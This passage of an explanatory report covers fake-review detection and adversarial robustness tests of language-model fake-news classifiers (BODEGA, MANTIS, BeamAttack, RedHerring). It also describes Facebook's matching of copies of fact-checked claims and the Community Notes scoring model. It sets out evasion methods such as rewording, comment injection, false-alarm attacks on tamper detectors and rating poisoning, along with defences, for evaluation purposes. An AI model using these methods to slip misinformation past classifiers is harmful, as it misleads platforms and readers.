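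The 99.98% and the 50% can therefore both be right. A classifier trained on one set of AI models can recognise more reviews from those models, while people and untrained models fail on reviews from a source they have never studied. A platform is somewhere between these cases, because it can collect plenty of examples but doesn't know which model a broker will use next month. Schäfer and colleagues also built a smaller collection using the same prompts and three other language models, which could be used to test that situation. Running their classifier on the 50 reviews from the Amazon experiment would be another easy and useful check.

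### AI-written and fake are different things

Even a perfect detector of AI text would not reliably detect fake reviews. Participants in the Amazon experiment had to imagine working in quality assurance and flag "suspicious fake reviews", but the experiment counted reviews as fake only because AI had written them. It counted the other 25 as real because they came from Amazon's customers, some of whom could have been paid.

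Whether AI wrote a review and whether the reviewer had the experience are separate questions, and all four combinations occur.

| | Real experience | No real experience |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by a person** | An ordinary honest review | The hotel reviews that paid workers wrote in 2011 |
| **Written by AI** | A traveller's polished account of a real stay | Lambency's reviews in its customers' names |

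Shoppers need to know whether a review is genuine, but an AI-text detector checks only whether AI wrote it. A person with dyslexia, or one writing in a second language, may use AI to write a clear and accurate description of a bad meal. Someone recruited to review an Amazon product in exchange for a refund may write a fake review without AI.

Suppose a site receives 100,000 reviews and 10% are fake. AI wrote 60% of the fakes, and 15% of honest customers also used AI to write their reviews. A detector that identified AI-written text perfectly would flag 6,000 fakes and 13,500 honest reviews. Its precision at finding fakes would be 31% and its recall 60%.

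The odds formula explains this result. AI text is four times as common among fake reviews as among honest ones, so finding it multiplies the odds that a review is fake by four, from 1:9 to 4:9. AI writing becomes weaker evidence of fraud as more honest customers adopt it. If AI use grew to 90% of fake reviews and 50% of honest ones, finding AI text would multiply the odds by only 1.8, and precision would fall to about 17%.

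Yelp's and Tripadvisor's bans on AI-written reviews avoid the problem. A site is entitled to want its customers' own words, and AI makes it cheaper to produce fakes in bulk. But a platform that enforces such a ban should not count every review it removes as fake. The distinction between AI-written and fake reviews also matters in law, as in the US case against the AI writing tool Rytr. Most platforms should probably treat AI text as one weak signal that a review is fake and remove the review only when other evidence supports the suspicion.

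### Evidence that doesn't depend on the text

Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems are open to mechanised fraud unless they can reliably verify purchases. Verification would stop many of the people Reputifly paid to review businesses they had never used. It would not have stopped the refund trade on Amazon or the fakes at Lambency, because those purchases were real. To stop the Lambency fakes, the site would have needed confirmation from the customer as well as proof of a sale, though confirmation by text message would put off some honest reviewers.

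Customer records help most when a review contains no text. Mothership's *S'pore beauty chain hit by chain of dubious 1-star Google reviews* (2026) describes a spa chain that received a burst of one-star ratings, mostly without comments, after someone offered over WhatsApp to remove negative reviews. A language model could not have judged the ratings without comments. The chain couldn't match the reviewers to its customer records, but Google doesn't hold those records, and a business could claim not to recognise a genuine critic. A platform would need to see the records, or ask the reviewer for a receipt, before acting on such a complaint.

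Shared reviewers helped to identify review buyers on Amazon, and they would also help to identify the customers of a broker like Reputifly. If a broker has N posters and picks k of them at random for each business, two of its customers will share k²/N reviewers on average. With 200 posters and 20 reviews per business, that average is two. Two unrelated businesses that each drew 20 reviewers at random from a city's 500,000 would share an average of 0.0008. Real customers don't choose at random, and two popular restaurants on the same street may share many reviewers. But a funeral home, a hair salon and a hamper shop that repeatedly share reviewers would deserve an investigator's attention, even if the reviews were well written.

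## Laboratory tests of fake-news classifiers

A false news story has no sales record or receipt to check, so many fake-news classifiers judge an article by its text alone. The author can keep rewriting that text until the classifier no longer flags it. Researchers use robustness tests to measure how well a classifier still detects false stories after such rewriting.

### What a robustness test measures

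A tester takes an item that the classifier judged correctly, changes it while keeping its meaning, and submits it again to see whether the verdict flips. The share of items whose verdict flips, called the attack success rate, means little by itself, because anyone can get a false story accepted by replacing it with unrelated, harmless text. Testers therefore also measure how much of the original remains. They count attempts too, since a classifier that fails only on the 900th version of a story may be safe on a platform that blocks an account after ten attempts.

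Rewording can cause false positives as well as false negatives, and false positives can occur even without an attacker. If a livelier style is enough to make a true story look fake, a classifier will also flag honest reporting from a newspaper that always writes that way.

### The BODEGA benchmark

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, introduced BODEGA, a benchmark that puts different classifiers and attacks through the same tests. It has four tasks:

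- **Hyperpartisan news:** whole articles, labelled by the political bias of the outlet that published them.
- **Propaganda:** single sentences from news articles, labelled by whether they use a propaganda technique such as flag-waving.
- **Fact-checking:** one-sentence claims, each paired with Wikipedia passages that support or refute it.
- **Rumours:** Twitter threads about events such as the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, including the replies.

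Only the fact-checking task provides any evidence about whether a claim is true, so in the other three tasks the classifier has to learn what unreliable text tends to sound like.

The researchers trained four classifiers for each task. One was a BiLSTM, a small neural network that starts with no knowledge of language. The others were BERT, an older language model, and two sizes of Google's Gemma, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. They then ran eight published attack programs against each classifier and gave every altered text a score:

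BODEGA score = F × M × C

An attack's score on each text is F × M × C. F is 1 if the attack flips the classifier's verdict and 0 if it doesn't. M measures how similar the original and altered texts are in meaning, and C measures how similar they are in spelling, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The final score is the average over all the texts. On the fact-checking task, the best attack flipped 83% of verdicts, with an average M of 0.72 and C of 0.95, so its score was about 0.83 × 0.72 × 0.95 = 0.57.

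The next table shows the highest-scoring attack on each task, averaged over the four classifiers.

| Task | Verdicts flipped | BODEGA score | Attempts per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 90% | 0.56 | 910 |
| Propaganda | 84% | 0.49 | 887 |
| Fact-checking | 83% | 0.57 | 153 |
| Rumours | 62% | 0.25 | 860 |

Rumours were the hardest to attack, perhaps because each of the many posts in a thread gives the classifier some evidence. Long articles needed many attempts but were easy to alter without losing the message, since they repeat their main points.

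These tests counted every changed verdict, including wrong verdicts that became right. Przybyła and colleagues also ran a version closer to a propagandist's situation, using only unreliable items that the classifier had correctly flagged. The table gives the best attack's BODEGA score against each classifier. A lower score means a more robust classifier.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
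|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The paper's best-known finding is that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. That figure comes from the fact-checking task, where the attack score rose from 0.41 to 0.52. The score also includes how similar the altered text is to the original, so the figure doesn't mean that 27% more verdicts flipped. On hyperpartisan news, the larger Gemma was much harder to attack than BERT, and the differences on the other two tasks are small for tests with a few hundred items at most. The results show that a more accurate classifier isn't always more robust. Gemma was better than BERT at fact-checking unaltered claims but easier to mislead, and the researchers could not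 explain why. The results are limited evidence about today's language models, which are far more capable than either.

### Did the altered texts keep their meaning?

Przybyła and colleagues read 80 of the highest-scoring altered texts from one attack on the BiLSTM. In 14 of them, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. One alteration changed a film's release year from 1986 to 1987, which made a true claim false, so a classifier would have been right to change its classification. The problem was worst for rumours, where 8 of the 20 texts had changed substantially. Since these were the best-scoring texts, the share is probably higher among ordinary alterations counted as successes.

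Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) later reported an even higher attack success rate of over 99% in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, although the paper also gives an overall rate of 97%. But when human judges checked a sample of the altered texts, they found that only 7% had kept their original meaning, while 63% had changed meaning and 30% were nonsense.

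The sample came only from the fact-checking task, where one wrong word can reverse a claim, and nearly all of it targeted a single hardened classifier. Longer articles may have kept their meaning better. But a story that passes because it no longer makes the false claim is useless to a propagandist, so for short claims the rate of useful successes could be closer to 7% than to 99%.

### Rewriting whole articles

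Language models can now rewrite an entire article in a new style while keeping its facts, which may preserve the meaning better than swapping individual words. *MANTIS* (2026) tests three kinds of rewriting: changes to writing style, to emotional tone, and to whether the article seems meant to inform the public or to attract engagement. The researchers made false stories sound more sober and true ones more sensational. Two annotators checked 60 rewritten articles and agreed that 58 had kept their factual claims.

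The tests used political stories from PolitiFact and celebrity news from GossipCop, two fact-checking sites. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 46% of initially correct verdicts flipped under at least one of the three rewrites. For a BERT classifier trained on similar stories, 15% flipped on politics and 18% on celebrity news. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose language model not trained for the task, did worst, with 46% flipped on politics and 35% on celebrity news.

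A poor classifier can also have a low flip rate. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash judged only 60% of the celebrity stories correctly, on a test where guessing would score 50%, and it changed its verdict on only 10% of the stories it had judged correctly. A classifier that calls almost everything real will seldom change its verdict, however the text is rewritten.

*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026) tests attacks meant to change only the tone of news stories. Making true political stories negative and false ones positive lowered the F1 score of a classifier based on RoBERTa from 81.3% to 59.8%. The effect of tone alone may be somewhat smaller, because an expert who checked ten of the negative versions found changed facts in three, mostly in quotations.

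Neutral wording caused different errors in different classifiers. Llama tended to accept neutrally worded stories as real and caught only 25% of the false celebrity stories. SheepDog, which its developers designed to withstand changes in writing style, marked 93% of the true celebrity stories as fake, and its F1 score fell from 77% to 40%.

In *MANTIS*, SheepDog had no such trouble with changes of tone in celebrity news and scored 76%. The two results are probably compatible, because *MANTIS* made the false stories neutral and the true stories more emotional. A classifier that marks neutral stories as fake gets those false stories right, so the test could not expose SheepDog's tendency to reject calm, accurate reporting. A robustness test that changes each kind of story in only one direction can miss errors that the opposite change would reveal.

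*MPCG* (Chong, Tang and Tung, 2025) used a language model to retell PolitiFact claims from the viewpoint of a Democrat, a Republican or a moderate over three rounds, imitating how rumours change as people pass them on. The best classifier's F1 score roughly halved after one round, from 71.7% on the original claims to 36.1%. That is close to guessing among the three possible labels (true, half true and false). Further rounds made little difference.

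This drop is weak evidence that rewording alone defeats classifiers. Retelling often changed a claim's content, so each retold claim needed a new label, which a small language model assigned. When Chong and colleagues tested that model on the original claims, its F1 score was at best 61%. If many of the new labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier would have scored badly. Human fact-checkers would have to label a few hundred of the retold claims to show how much of the drop is real.

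### Comments and shares

Some classifiers also consider how people respond to a story. This gives them evidence that the story's author didn't write, but other people can manipulate it. According to Przybyła and colleagues, Le and colleagues showed in 2020 that adding text below an article, for example as a reader's comment, could change a classifier's verdict without changing the article. Other researchers have manipulated signs of social engagement, such as which accounts share a story.

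If a classifier has learned that sceptical replies often accompany false stories, friendly comments may help a false story pass, and hostile comments from many accounts may get an accurate one flagged. Shares may have the same effects if the classifier treats some accounts as more trustworthy than others. A political group could therefore use comments to suppress an opponent's accurate article even though it can't edit the article itself.

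A comment attack may cost little, since fake engagement was cheap in the NATO-accredited centre's test purchases. But the accounts bought in those tests left traces, and a platform would weaken the attack by ignoring comments from suspicious accounts. Laboratory tests of comment attacks usually leave out this filtering.

### What defences achieve

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which engineers alter their own training examples, keep the correct labels, and train the classifier on both the original and altered versions. It works best against the kinds of alteration the engineers thought of. Fazla and colleagues tested a RoBERTa classifier trained this way. An older attack flipped 32% of its propaganda verdicts, compared with 70% for an ordinary BERT classifier. On fact-checking, the two classifiers did about equally badly, with 79% and 77% of their verdicts flipped. The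 newer attack flipped at least 87% of the RoBERTa classifier's verdicts on every task.

Choosing the training examples well makes a difference. The *MANTIS* researchers prepared six rewritten versions of each article and trained their classifier on the original plus whichever version it currently found hardest. The training minimises

L = λ × L(original) + (1 − λ) × L(hardest version)

where each L on the right is a measure of error and λ sets how much weight the original gets. On celebrity news, this cut the share of correct verdicts that flipped to 5.1%, compared with 9.0% when they chose a version at random and 9.1% with no rewritten versions at all. Most of the benefit therefore came from picking the hardest version. On political news the rate was 7.5%, against 8.6% for the best earlier method, but with only 90 test articles that is a difference of about one article.

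Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, compared many defences on a collection of tweets about news events, some of them rumours. They tested each defence against four kinds of alteration. For each defence, the table shows the attack success rate of the most effective kind, since a determined attacker would use that one.

| Defence | Highest attack success rate |
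|---|---|
| None (ordinary BERT) | 75% |
| Adversarial training | 63% |
| Detecting and restoring altered text | 41% |
| Cleaning up the text with a language model | 35% |
| Averaging over paraphrases, one classifier | 32% |
| Combining several classifiers (three earlier methods) | 24% to 27% |
| Averaging over paraphrases, five classifiers | 20% |

The researchers devised the paraphrasing defence themselves. A language model writes several new versions of each incoming post, the classifier scores the original and the new versions, and the system uses the average. Suppose an altered rumour scores 0.30, below a threshold of 0.50, but five paraphrases of it score 0.80 each. The average is about 0.72, so the system still catches the rumour, because the paraphrases no longer contain the wording that misled the classifier.

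Chai and colleagues also derive a guarantee. If the classifier's scores for texts with the same meaning have variance σ², and their average lies a distance δ on the correct side of the threshold, then with N paraphrases

probability of a correct verdict ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1) × δ²)

With σ² = 0.04 and δ = 0.2, the guarantee is 83% for five paraphrases and 95% for nineteen. It is weaker in practice because the calculation treats the scores as independent. If the classifier misjudges the whole topic, all the paraphrases will get similar wrong scores, and adding more won't help. Each post also needs a call to a language model and many extra scores. This would be expensive for a platform to do for billions of posts, but it could afford to do it for the few that are spreading fast.

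Combining classifiers helped more than any single-classifier defence in the comparison. An altered text has to be misclassified by most of them at once, and they don't all make the same mistakes. Even the best combination failed on one altered text in five.

Another approach is to give the classifier evidence from outside the article. *RADAR* (2026) describes a classifier that retrieves relevant material and trains against a program that keeps rewriting false stories. The classifier's performance generally improved from one round to the next. Retrieval makes the article's wording less important, although an attacker may then try to plant false evidence for the classifier to find.

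### Detecting altered text can backfire

A platform can also run a separate program that checks for tampering and sends suspicious texts to a moderator. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) found that deliberately triggering false alarms could lower the accuracy of three such programs by an average of 20 to 71 percentage points, depending on the program and the type of text. The main classifier kept giving correct verdicts, which made the tampering alarm look unreliable to a moderator. A majority of three human annotators agreed with the alarm on 41% of these texts, compared with 67% of texts from an ordinary attack.

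This attack targets the detector's capacity and reputation. If it causes enough false alarms, a company may switch the detector off, which would make ordinary evasion easier.

Rusert also found a simple partial remedy. The main classifier's confidence tends to be low on ordinary attacks and high on false alarms, so the system can ignore an alarm when confidence is high. On news articles, this raised one program's accuracy on the misleading texts from 35% to 83% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary attacks from 97% to 89%. The tests used news topics and film reviews rather than fake news, and an attacker who knew about the check might find a way around it.

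### From the laboratory to a platform

Attackers in laboratory tests have several advantages that they wouldn't have on a platform. In BODEGA, they could make unlimited attempts and saw the classifier's numerical score after each one, so they could tell whether they were getting closer to fooling it. On a platform, they would usually see only what happened to the post, and they may not notice if it quietly reaches fewer people. The attackers in Chai and colleagues' tests also knew how the classifier worked, whereas platforms keep their models secret and update them.

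A limit on attempts helps more when new accounts are expensive. The best attack on BODEGA's fact-checking task needed about 153 attempts per claim. If a platform closed an account after every rejected post, 153 replacements would cost about €1.50 at the one-cent price that the NATO-accredited centre found on X and Instagram, but €110 at VKontakte's 72 cents. The limit would also slow the attacker, which matters more for a false story about tomorrow's election than for a health myth that circulates for years.

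Keeping a classifier's model secret may protect it less than it seems to. Przybyła and colleagues expect many classifiers to share weaknesses because developers build them on the same few language models. If so, an attacker could practise on a public model and submit only the finished text to the platform. The researchers did not test how often this works against a different classifier, and it is one of the most useful things a future benchmark could measure.

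Most of these tests leave out evidence that platforms have, such as an account's age and past behaviour. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) compares two classifiers that identify automated accounts on Twitter, one using tweet text and the other using account behaviour. The researchers rewrote the bots' tweets to match human habits in links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters. The text classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random bot as more suspicious than a random person, fell from 0.842 to 0.785. The behaviour classifier's AUC stayed at 0.981.

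The researchers changed only the text, so they could hardly have affected the classifier that uses behaviour instead. The result shows that behaviour is a valuable second source of evidence, but it doesn't show that behaviour is hard to fake. The test also concerns bots rather than false news, and a real person who believes a false story and shares it from a ten-year-old account will look normal.

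Laboratory tests also make classifiers look better than they would on a platform, even with no attackers. Most of the news tests contain equal numbers of true and false stories. The *MANTIS* classifier classified 79% of the celebrity stories correctly. If only 5% of the stories on a platform were false and the classifier was equally accurate on true and false ones, only about 16% of the stories it flagged would be false, far too few to justify removing posts automatically. Przybyła and colleagues recommend using such classifiers to decide which posts human moderators check first, which would also help against crude alterations that a person notices at once.

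Attackers need only some of their attempts to work, an advantage that a success rate doesn't capture. If rewriting gets only 5% of false stories past a classifier, a propagandist who tries 20 different stories still has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the outcomes are independent. That may be enough for someone who wants to discredit an election and doesn't care which story does it. A seller has less freedom, because the fake reviews must praise a particular product.

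A platform could measure the real risk by giving approved researchers a copy of its detector, including the account checks and human review, and limiting their attempts as it limits an ordinary user's. It could publish the share of false stories that got through and how long they stayed up, without revealing how the researchers had altered them. The researchers should also submit accurate stories to count false positives.

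Once one version of a false story gets past a classifier, attackers can also post it from thousands of accounts without having to find another. But repetition gives the platform more chances to notice the story. After a fact-checker has rated one copy false, the platform no longer has to judge the claim and only has to recognise the other copies, including altered ones, as Facebook tries to do.

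## Facebook: finding copies of claims already rated false

Facebook launched its fact-checking programme in late 2016. It pays independent organisations to rate viral posts, but they can examine only a few of the false claims in circulation, so software has to apply each verdict to copies of the same claim. The programme ended in the United States in 2025 and continues in many other countries.

### From one rating to many labels

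Meta's *How fact-checking works* describes the process outside the United States. Software picks out posts that are probably false, based partly on user reports and comments that express disbelief. Facebook may show these posts lower in people's feeds before fact-checkers review them. Fact-checkers can also choose posts themselves. They call sources, consult public data or check whether a photo is authentic, then rate the post.

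| Rating | Notice on the post | Reach in the feed | Counts towards penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or Altered | Yes | Cut sharply | Yes |
| Partly False | Yes | Cut less | No |
| Missing Context | Yes | Usually unchanged | No |
| Satire or True | No warning | Unchanged | No |

The software then searches for identical or nearly identical posts, adds the notice to them and may reduce their reach too. Facebook doesn't delete a post just because a fact-checker rated it false. Opinions and politicians' statements are exempt from rating, according to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*.

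Facebook penalizes a whole page for repeated False or Altered ratings. For 90 days, according to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, it shows all of the page's posts to fewer people, stops recommending the page and bars it from advertising or earning money. In *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (2021), Facebook extended the loss of reach to individual users' accounts.

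### How similar must a copy be?

Matching programs typically turn each image into a list of numbers that describes its visual features. Images that look alike produce similar lists. The program calculates how similar two lists are and treats the new image as a copy if the score is above a threshold. Other software extracts the words in an image to compare them with other text.

In this invented example, a fact-checker has rated a meme false, and the program compares five other posts with it.

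| Post | Similarity | Deserves the label? | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | Yes | Labelled | Labelled |
| Correction showing the meme with "FALSE" across it | 0.93 | No | Left alone | Labelled |
| Cropped copy | 0.90 | Yes | Missed | Labelled |
| Parody of the meme | 0.87 | No | Left alone | Labelled |
| Copy on a new background | 0.80 | Yes | Missed | Missed |

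The tight threshold misses both altered copies. The loose threshold catches the cropped copy but also wrongly labels the correction and the parody. No threshold gets all five right, because the correction looks more like the original than either altered copy does.

Even a low error rate produces many false positives at Facebook's scale. The company said it had labelled more than 150 million pieces of content between March and September 2020, according to KPBS's *Tiny Changes Let False Claims About COVID-19, Voting Evade Facebook Fact Checks*. If 1% of those labels were wrong, that would be more than 1.5 million errors.

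Meta generally doesn't label a post that makes a similar claim in different words, because a small change in phrasing can make a false claim true. For example, "The polling place has moved" may be false in one town and true in another. But the policy means some false copies go unlabelled even when the software works as Meta intends.

### What Avaaz found in 2020

The campaign group Avaaz tested the system before the 2020 US presidential election and reported the results in *How Facebook’s AI is failing American voters ahead of Election Day* (2020). Its researchers listed claims that Facebook's American partners had debunked, then searched for them with CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool for tracking public posts. Of the 1,776 posts in their sample, 738, or about 42%, had no label. Avaaz estimated that people had viewed those posts 142 million times.

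Cropping an image, changing its background or retyping its text was often enough to avoid Facebook's label for false claims. CNN's *Facebook can't catch misinformation it's already identified as false, activist group says* describes two versions of a false claim that mail-in ballots needed extra postage. Facebook had labelled the version with a purple background, which had 14,000 shares, but not the version with a blue background, which had 20,000. CNN's reporters confirmed several of the activist group's examples.

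Avaaz gave Facebook its evidence on 1 October. Six days later, 4% of the 738 posts had labels, another 3% seemed to be gone, and the other 93% were unchanged. This is harder to excuse than missing the posts originally, because Facebook no longer had to find them. However, it may not have accepted that all of them were copies.

Facebook replied that the findings "don't accurately reflect the actions we've taken" and that it had penalised most of the pages and groups the campaigners had named. The reply is consistent with the 93% figure, because Facebook can penalise a page without labelling its posts. Some of the unlabelled posts may therefore have been reaching fewer people by then, though outsiders could see only that the labels were missing.

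The campaigners had an interest in finding failures, because a high count supported their demand that Facebook label every variation of a debunked claim and send corrections to everyone who had seen one. They also found the posts by searching for particular claims, so 42% is not a reliable estimate of the share of all copies that Facebook missed. Their total includes retyped claims, which Facebook might not have considered close enough to label. The 142 million views are also an estimate, and some probably came before a fact-checker had rated the claim.

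Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop software that finds known images of child abuse, said in Vice's *How Facebook Allows Misinformation to Spread Even After It's Flagged* that the technology to detect such simple variations "absolutely exists". He is probably right about cropped images and new backgrounds. But Facebook also has to distinguish people spreading a meme from people correcting it, a problem that hardly arises with images that are illegal to share in any context.

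### Twenty-three copies of one meme

Two researchers then checked Facebook's labels independently for Columbia Journalism Review's *Five Days of Facebook Fact-Checking* (2020). They took more than 70 claims that Facebook's US partners had debunked between 1 and 5 October 2020, during part of which President Trump was in hospital with Covid-19. They found over 1,100 posts containing those claims on Facebook and Instagram, and fewer than half had labels.

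Coverage varied widely from claim to claim.

| Debunked claim | Posts found | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| A vaccination plan relied on force | 37 | 70% |
| A photo showed bacteria from a face mask | 44 | 66% |
| Trump boarded his helicopter with an oxygen device | 41 | 35% |
| *The Simpsons* had shown Trump in a coffin | 51 | Under 40% |
| "Other Black kids" murdered a Chicago teenager | 23 | 9% |

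In the last row, two of the 23 copies had a fact-check label. The images were all very similar, but the two labelled copies had a white border down one side, and some of the others named a Reddit forum as their source. In another case, replacing "WY" with "Wyoming" in a list of states was enough for a copy to go unlabelled. Facebook did better on the two claims about masks and vaccines, perhaps because it had promised to make a special effort against false claims about Covid-19.

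Facebook's warning labels could also disappear. Three posts linked to a tweet that a fact-checker had rated false. When the tweet's author deleted it, the posts lost their warning but still displayed the tweet's text.

Fact-checkers spent time labeling copies the software had missed, which left less time for checking new claims. One partner had an employee who attached old verdicts to new posts, and another often set aside a day a week for the job.

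The researchers looked for at least 20 examples of each claim, so their sample was not random either. They also saw only public posts. One false vaccine story had more than 700,000 interactions on Facebook, but only 42,000 of them (6%) were on posts the researchers could see. Facebook told them it looked for "near-identical versions" of rated posts but did not explain the inconsistencies they found.

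Like the test purchases, both studies did not count false positives, so a looser matching threshold would have improved Facebook's results even if it had put warnings on thousands of corrections. A fairer test would take a random sample of rated claims, collect posts resembling each one, and have people who could not see Facebook's labels decide which posts should be labeled.

### What one missed label is worth to a page

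A missed label matters most to a page that is close to a penalty. In 2020 a page typically lost reach if it shared false information more than twice in 90 days, according to Columbia Journalism Review. If Facebook missed the third post, the page's other posts kept their full audience.

If a page earns $1,000 a week, $200 of it from one false post, a label on that post might cost the page the $200. A label that also triggers a 90-day ban on earning money would cost it about $12,900.

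The chance of a penalty depends heavily on what share of copies the software catches. Facebook had labelled 58% of the posts in the Avaaz sample. At that rate, a page that publishes three debunked posts in 90 days has a 20% chance of getting labels on all three, assuming each post is caught or missed independently. If Facebook caught 90%, the chance would be 73%. Misses are probably not independent, because a page can reuse an alteration that has worked before.

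Avaaz identified 119 pages that had shared at least three debunked claims in a year, and estimated that everything those pages published had attracted 5.2 billion views. Forty-six of the pages had shared unlabelled copies of debunked claims. Better matching might not have stopped all of these pages. Columbia Journalism Review also cites an NBC investigation that found senior Facebook employees oversaw a process that let some conservative outlets have strikes removed.

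More recent evidence suggests that pages can keep earning money after many ratings. What to Fix's *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026) covers 290 Facebook pages that Raskrinkavanje, a Bosnian fact-checker working with Meta, had fact-checked at least ten times between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 51 had at some point belonged to a Facebook programme that pays for content. One page received 30 "false" ratings during a single payment contract. Meta invited nine of the pages, including one with 464 fact-checks, to join its newest payment programme.

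Of the pages whose payments Meta stopped, 84% later got them back. Over half of the restrictions ended within a month and some after two days, although Meta's published penalty lasts 90 days. Some pages may have corrected their posts or won a dispute, but What to Fix found several that regained payments while Raskrinkavanje's ratings still stood. The study covers one fact-checker's ratings, mostly in one small country, and Meta may have cancelled some of those ratings under rules that outsiders can't see. Meta did not answer the researchers' questions.

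### Lost children and escaped snakes

Penalties deter a page with an audience to lose but do little against someone who uses a new account for each batch of posts. In *Missing children, lost dogs and escaped snakes* (2023), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact counted more than 1,200 hoaxes of this kind in local Facebook groups in about a year, affecting at least 115 communities across the UK.

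On 2 July 2023, a page named Ella Fisher posted in a Doncaster group that a five-year-old called Sofia had gone missing on her bike. Within days, it had posted almost identical appeals in more than 30 groups around the country. The girl in the photo was not missing or called Sofia, and the picture came from a BBC story about two stolen dogs.

The next evening, after the Doncaster appeal had been shared more than 100 times, the poster replaced it with an offer of free chocolate hampers. An edited Facebook post keeps its likes and shares, so the offer appeared to have the support of people who had only wanted to find a child. Links in such posts often led through an intermediate website to a real company, which paid a small commission for each referral. Full Fact traced only a small sample and found no proven case of a reader losing money. Many hoaxes never turned into adverts.

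The hoaxes have also made some local groups hard to use, and owners whose pets really are missing now face accusations of fraud.

Copies that share a photo and differ mainly in the place name should be fairly easy to match. But the hoaxers often turned off comments, so neighbours couldn't warn one another and Facebook's software couldn't detect the disbelieving comments it checks for. Once a hoaxer replaces the appeal with an advert, the post no longer resembles the hoax that a fact-checker rated. Closing accounts didn't end the problem. A group that searches for stolen dogs said it had reported more than 200 accounts for the Sofia hoax alone.

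Meta deleted an example the charity sent it and the account behind it, and the Ella Fisher page later disappeared too. Meta said it was investing in new ways to stop scams. It had not replied to the charity's April 2023 letter asking what it would do about hoaxes that nobody had reported.

Full Fact's *Hoax posts still rife on Facebook 18 months on* reports that in February 2025 the charity debunked nine more hoaxes, which had appeared in at least 47 communities. Frankel wrote to Meta again that March (*Full Fact's Hoax Post Investigation*, 2025). Meta funds the charity's work on Facebook posts, so the charity has a financial interest in the programme's survival. Full Fact counted hoaxes rather than missing labels, so its figures can't be used to calculate how many copies Facebook caught.

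### Where the programme stands in 2026

Meta announced on 7 January 2025 that it would end fact-checking in the United States. The decision affected ten US partners, according to PolitiFact, while Meta had similar arrangements in about 119 countries. Meta stopped reducing the reach of fact-checked posts for American users and stopped giving strikes to US-based accounts, though it may still limit some hoaxes. It replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, in which users write corrections and Meta publishes a correction if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

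Cagé, Gallo and colleagues (2025) provide the best estimate of what fact-checking achieved in *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*. They followed the stories that the news agency AFP considered fact-checking over 18 months, and compared the ones it checked with similar ones it did not. A fact-check reduced a story's circulation on Facebook by about 8%, and the whole effect came from stories rated False. People also deleted their posts more than twice as often when the story was fact-checked, and people with posts in fact-checked stories became less likely to share misinformation later.

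An 8% reduction is small for a system that sharply cuts the reach of the posts it labels. Missed copies may be part of the reason, but many stories probably spread mostly before the verdict. The comparison is also imperfect because AFP left some stories aside when it couldn't find definitive evidence, as the news site Indicator notes, and such stories may spread differently from claims that are easy to disprove.

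Indicator reported in January that Meta had renewed many fact-checking contracts outside the United States to the end of 2026, often for much less money. Early in the year, Meta said it had no concrete plans to end the programme in Europe, according to XYZ's *Meta’s fact-checking U-turn*. In August, under pressure from the EU, Meta and TikTok agreed to fact-check false claims about the border of Ceuta, a Spanish city in North Africa, after nearly 100 people died in a surge there (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy*).

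Latin America may lose its fact-checkers first. On 9 September 2026, Meta said it had begun testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there, but gave no date for the replacement. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation, objected and pointed out that the notes often rely on fact-checkers' work.

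The newest measurement of coverage is for notes on Instagram rather than labels on Facebook. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had debunked since April 2025 and found that only 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% on X, which has used such notes for longer. Under the old programme, a partner's rating put a label directly on the post it had checked, so the software only had to find the copies, but now most of the original posts go without a correction too.

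Meta replied that in the United States its notes appear on twice as many posts a day as fact-checkers' labels did, and that its system needs time to develop. Both sets of figures can be correct if users write notes about different claims from those AFP checks. But notes carry no penalties, so an American page no longer risks losing reach or income when its posts receive them.

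## Community Notes: scoring corrections by agreement across viewpoints

X, then called Twitter, began piloting Community Notes in January 2021. Volunteers write short corrections, called notes, on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. A bridging algorithm, rather than a fact-checker or employee, chooses which notes appear, using a scoring method that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Meta adopted the same core method when it replaced its American fact-checkers.

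Rewording a post does little against this system, because people, not a text classifier, judge the post. A manipulator has to corrupt the ratings, which is poisoning rather than evasion. A political group might vote down an accurate note to hide it, or vote up a misleading one so that it appears under an opponent's truthful post. Hiding a note is valuable because people share a post less once it has one. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's Community Notes team, cites a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

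### The scoring model

A volunteer can rate a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. It then looks for the numbers that best explain all the ratings in this equation:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- **μ** is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, about 0.17 on X.
- **i_u** is the leniency of rater u, which is high for someone who calls most notes helpful.
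- **i_n** is the helpfulness of note n that the other terms can't explain.
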